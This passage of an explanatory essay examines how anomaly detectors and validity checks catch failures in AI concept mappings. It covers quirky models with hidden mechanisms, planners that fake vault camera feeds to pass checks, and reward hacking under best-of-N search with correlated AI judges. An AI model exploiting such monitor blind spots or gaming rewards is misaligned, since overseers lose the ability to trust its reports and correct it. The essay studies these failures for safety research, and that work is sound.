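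They also tried a quirky addition model, and a version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used the original two names and kept the test questions as easy as the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition with plain activations, even with varied names and harder questions. Sentiment on Llama would be a more useful test, because the model had clearly learned Bob's rule there and the older detectors mostly failed.

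### What the tests leave out

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks the test cases, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC and still flag normal inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose anomaly scores are around 10 for Alice's easy questions, 30 for Alice's hard questions and 50 for Bob's hard questions. The AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's is 1. But someone who has only the trusted examples, Alice's easy questions, might set the threshold at 12, and the detector would then flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge this difficulty. Roger and colleagues partly solved it for the vault programs, where they had plenty of unlabelled data. They fitted two bell curves to the scores and chose a threshold meant to let through 5% of fake successes. It let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. This method needs enough failures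 to form a visible group, so it would not help with the first failure of a new kind.

The abnormal mechanisms in these experiments were also mostly artificial. Researchers fine-tuned a model to follow a rule or respond to a trigger, and many examples of the same anomaly appeared in the test. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. A mechanism that develops during ordinary training might be less distinct from the normal one, or there might be thousands of rare mechanisms instead of one common one. Few of these experiments included models trained to evade a detector, which would be an even harder test.

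A quirky model also switches between two mechanisms, and the trusted set contains only the good one. The human simulator never switches, so these detectors have no obvious way to catch it by examining the simulator alone. Mallen and Belrose mention this possibility and leave it to future work. A detector might do better by examining the predictor that forecasts the camera footage, and the vault programs come closest to testing this.

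Finally, none of the tests involves a real change of ontology. The sum of 12 and 14 is 26 whether Alice or Bob is answering, and a Python list either contains a Diamond object or does not. No concept becomes unsettled, and the model never replaces the terms it uses to describe the world, unlike de Blanc's agent, which does so when it learns that the corridor has a fifth cell. An experiment on unsettled concepts would need a different design, because researchers could not score a detector on a case like the first heart operations without first deciding whether the detector should flag it.

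## What limits every validity check?

Researchers will probably build better detectors than the ones in these experiments, but they would still have to fit each check to a limited set of examples and score it on concepts whose correct labels may be unsettled. They would also still be looking for rare failures, often in states that a planner had picked from thousands because those states scored well.

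### A check has its own validity region

"The mapping holds here" is itself a concept. To recognise it, people fit a second function to states where they know whether the mapping was right, and they can trust that function only within its own validity region. A third function could indicate where the second one holds, but however many functions people add, they have to trust the last one on states that nobody has tested.

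For a yes-or-no concept with a definite answer, a perfect check would amount to a perfect translation, because anyone could correct all of the mapping's errors by reversing the flagged answers. If the mapping gives "the diamond is safe" and a perfect check flags that answer, the diamond must be gone. Noticing a failure can be easier than translating correctly only because a check may raise false alarms.

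A cautious check needs to identify only some set of states inside the validity region, and it can flag everything else. At one extreme, the set could contain just the labelled examples, which would make the check safe but useless. Including any other state requires an assumption about how it relates to the labelled ones. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that learning is "hopeless" without any relationship between training and test data.

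Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, studied how hard it is to learn when to abstain. Like Rejectron, their learner must make few errors on new inputs while rejecting few familiar ones. No learner can guarantee a correct answer on every new input, so the option to abstain makes the task possible. But the task seems to take more computation than learning to classify familiar inputs. A conjunction, such as "yellow and heavy and metallic", is easy to learn from correct labels. An efficient way to learn when to abstain on conjunctions would also solve a harder problem about learning logical formulas, which had long been open in 2021.

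Kalai and Kanade also show that a check may need a different kind of rule from the one the mapping uses. Suppose every available rule is a straight line through the centre of a page, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The labelled examples lie due north and due south, and new inputs lie due east and due west. The labels don't determine the answer for east or west, so a check should flag both. But any line through the centre puts east and west on opposite sides, so no single rule can flag both and accept the labelled examples. Their algorithm avoids this problem by first grouping the inputs by the mapping's answer. If the mapping gives "yes" for north and east, a line through the centre can flag east and accept north.

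*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach from single answers to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's actions in one environment, but only the states the expert passes through in a new one. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. The learner rarely stops in the old environment, and until it stops in the new one, it does nearly as well as the expert. By the paper's bound, with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, keeping both the stopping rate and the relative loss below 10% takes about two million runs from each environment.

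This guarantee depends on the expert's policy being among the candidates, and it weakens gradually if the best candidate only approximates the expert. The regress of checks therefore ends in an assumption, which is progress when the assumption is easier to trust than the mapping. To compare two readings of the gas with a partition, we only have to assume that the thermometers work. For a vault where every camera shows the same false scene, we have to assume that the candidates include something like the direct translator, which is most of what was in doubt.

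Responding cautiously to a flag also has drawbacks. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that this may be inadequate if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or if nobody can label the case correctly.

### Concepts without an answer key

People can end the regress by opening the vault and looking, but no observation will settle whether a concept applies if its meaning leaves the case undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the facts nor anything speakers have said or done determines whether the term applies. Waismann imagined going next door to look for a cat, finding one, and later seeing it grow to a gigantic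 size or come back from the dead. Ordinary usage does not determine whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 m. They can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the doubt will come from.

Many philosophers reply that terms for natural kinds are exceptions. On a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary samples, and science can discover what that nature is. Waismann asked what we would say of a substance that passed every test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Someone who defines gold by its atomic number can answer that it is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but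 they point out that how we classify things depends on our purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. "Gold" may therefore be a safer term to give an AI than "dead", which doctors, inheritance lawyers and grieving families use for different purposes.

Another criticism, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's argument as saying that no rules can determine every application of a term because we can't envisage every situation. But a rule can cover situations that nobody has envisaged, as the rule about protons does. The distinction matters for a validity check because more evidence helps only if there is an answer to find.

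Suppose a check flags the first heart operation, and researchers judge the flag by asking a panel whether the patient is dead and taking the majority's answer as the truth. If the panel splits six to four, this method treats a contested case as settled, and whether the flag counts as right depends on which side won the vote.

It seems better to score the check against how much people disagree, and count a flag as right if, say, at least a fifth of well-informed people dissent. This needs large panels, since ten people drawn at random from a population split 80 to 20 will all agree about 11% of the time. People may also disagree because they know different facts, or agree because the same false footage fooled them. The right answers also change over time. For example, once most people accept brain death as the definition of death, the check should stop flagging an operation it used to flag.

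Using AI judges instead of people would not remove the difficulty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems, which have correct answers, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A check could easily look good by one judge's scores there and bad by the other's.

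Shapiro and Roberts observe that some terms rest on presuppositions, and that the open texture of these terms becomes apparent when the presuppositions fail. Their example, from Simon Blackburn, is "mother", which normally presupposes that the woman who produces the egg also carries and raises the child. A more concrete check could test whether one person fills all these roles, and researchers could score its results against the facts. However, it would cover only the presuppositions that somebody had thought to list.

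### When failures are rare

Even with a perfect answer key, most flags will be wrong if failures are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of a million states lie outside the validity region, and a check catches 95% of them and falsely flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so 0.94% of its flags are correct.

Axelsson (2000) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions, and the same is true of checks on concept mappings. Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

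A check like this can still be well worth using. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the study of abstention to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's rule follows from comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that the mapping is right in a given state, let an error cost 1 and let abstaining cost c. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so abstaining is cheaper when

1 − p > c

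For any number of possible answers, the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) is to choose the most probable one unless its probability is 1 − c or less.

Suppose that inspecting the vault costs $100 and losing a diamond costs $1 million, so c is 0.01%. Inspecting the flagged states is worthwhile because the mapping fails in 0.94% of them, but it fails in only 5 of the 989,906 unflagged states, or 0.0005%, which is too few to justify inspection. Following the check costs about $1 million in inspections and $5 million in lost diamonds. Ignoring it would cost $100 million in lost diamonds, and inspecting every state would cost $100 million in inspections. The check therefore saves about $94 million compared with either alternative, even though more than 99% of its flags are false. By the same calculation, following this check is the best of the three policies whenever a failure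 costs between about 106 and 198,000 times as much as abstaining.

A validity check is limited by the accuracy of its probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this less of a problem, because one needs to know only which side of the threshold a case is on. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether an answer's probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

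But a change of setting can push the failure rate among unflagged states above the owner's threshold for inspection, which is 0.01%. If failures become a hundred times as common, 49% of flagged states and 0.05% of unflagged states are failures, so the owner should now inspect every state. The only sign in the check's output would be an increase in the share of flagged states, from 1.0% to 1.9%.

A second check with the same error rates can help a great deal, depending on whether the two make the same mistakes:

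| Checks | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10,094 | 95 | 0.94% | 5 |
| Two independent checks, flag if both do | 190 | 90 | 47% | 10 |
| Two independent checks, flag if either does | 19,998 | 99.75 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Two checks that always err together | 10,094 | 95 | 0.94% | 5 |

Real checks usually lie somewhere between independent and identical, as the correlated anomaly detectors did. Afrin and Shihab measure this for panels of AI judges by the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

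J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four were worth about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, and the panels worth somewhat more, because Afrin and Shihab estimated the errors by comparing the panel's scores with another AI judge's. Any noise in that judge's scores gets counted as an error that the whole panel shares.

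There is a proof that nobody can detect an error the judges share from their scores alone, just as comparing thermometers can't reveal that they all read 5 K too high. Detecting it takes outside evidence of quality, such as the result from a program that verifies the answer.

### Searching for high scores

The calculations so far assume that states arrive at random. But a planner searches many possible plans for the one with the best score, which can make a rare failure likely. Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans exploits a failure of the mapping, and a check misses 5% of those. A search over 100,000 plans will find about 100 exploits, and about five will pass the check. If exploits score no higher than ordinary plans, the planner has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of choosing one of the five. If they score higher than every ordinary plan, as a plan that perfectly fakes a camera feed might, the planner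 will almost certainly choose one.

Limiting the search is the obvious reply. In this example, 1 in 20,000 plans is an undetected exploit, so the chance that a search over N plans includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ᴺ

The chance is 5% for 1,000 plans, 39% for 10,000 and 99% for 100,000. To keep it below 1%, the planner can consider at most about 200 plans.

This trade-off also appears in reward models, which learn to predict how good people would find an answer. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how selecting from many answers can raise the predicted reward while lowering the actual quality.

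Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why ordinary tests can miss the problem. Rank all the answers that a model might write by their score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

As N grows, the chosen answer almost always comes from the top of the score distribution. With N = 64, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half of the time. A flaw confined to that 1% barely affects the reward model's average accuracy but can decide which answer wins. A flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores rarely affects the choice until N is about 1/δ. If the undetected exploits have the highest scores, a test with 100 plans would include one only 0.5% of the time, so it would reveal almost nothing about a search over 100,000.

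The effect of a large N depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on the answer's quality, more search never makes the chosen answer worse on average. If very large errors are common enough, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. It can become worse than random if the errors are largest for bad answers.

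Moderate searches often seem safe in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. They also ran four reward models on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy never declined by a statistically clear amount. When one of them saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was six percentage points lower at 256.

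Other reward models do much worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question. They also tested a validity check. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems, then lowered the score of any answer whose features it predicted badly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

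| Test | Reward model alone | Check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On school mathematics, the check nearly removed the decline. On BigBench-Hard, which was furthest from the training data, the combined method still lost 7.5 points and did worse than the check alone, so the reward model's score was misleading there. The check works partly by favouring the usual answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the check moved it to 996th, probably because the answer wasn't in the required format. Such a check might pass a tampering plan that looks ordinary and reject an honest plan that is unusual.

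Ensembles of reward models also help, but only partly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, a panel of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did no better on this measure than a plain average.

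Afrin and Shihab also limit how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its true quality. Leaving aside any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt, the expected excess is at most

√(2v ln K)

where K is the number of candidates and v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If v is 1, the limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.8 for 100,000, so a thousand times as much search raises it by only 58%. Four independent judges would halve these limits, but a panel worth 1.5 judges lowers them by only 18%. The result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. A successful attack on the cameras is a very large error, and a planner may find it far more often than a bell curve would predict.

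Setting the search limit at 200 plans requires knowing that at most 1 in 20,000 plans is an undetected exploit. Establishing this with 95% confidence would mean reliably inspecting about 60,000 randomly chosen plans and finding no undetected exploits. The limit also keeps the risk to 1% only for a single decision, so a planner that makes 100 decisions a day has a 63% chance of considering at least one undetected exploit each day.

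A planner that learns from the check's earlier verdicts can do more damage with the same number of plans, because it can concentrate on the kinds that passed. Afrin and Shihab's limit covers this search only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given everything the planner has already seen. They say the limit doesn't cover training in which the model and its evaluators change together.
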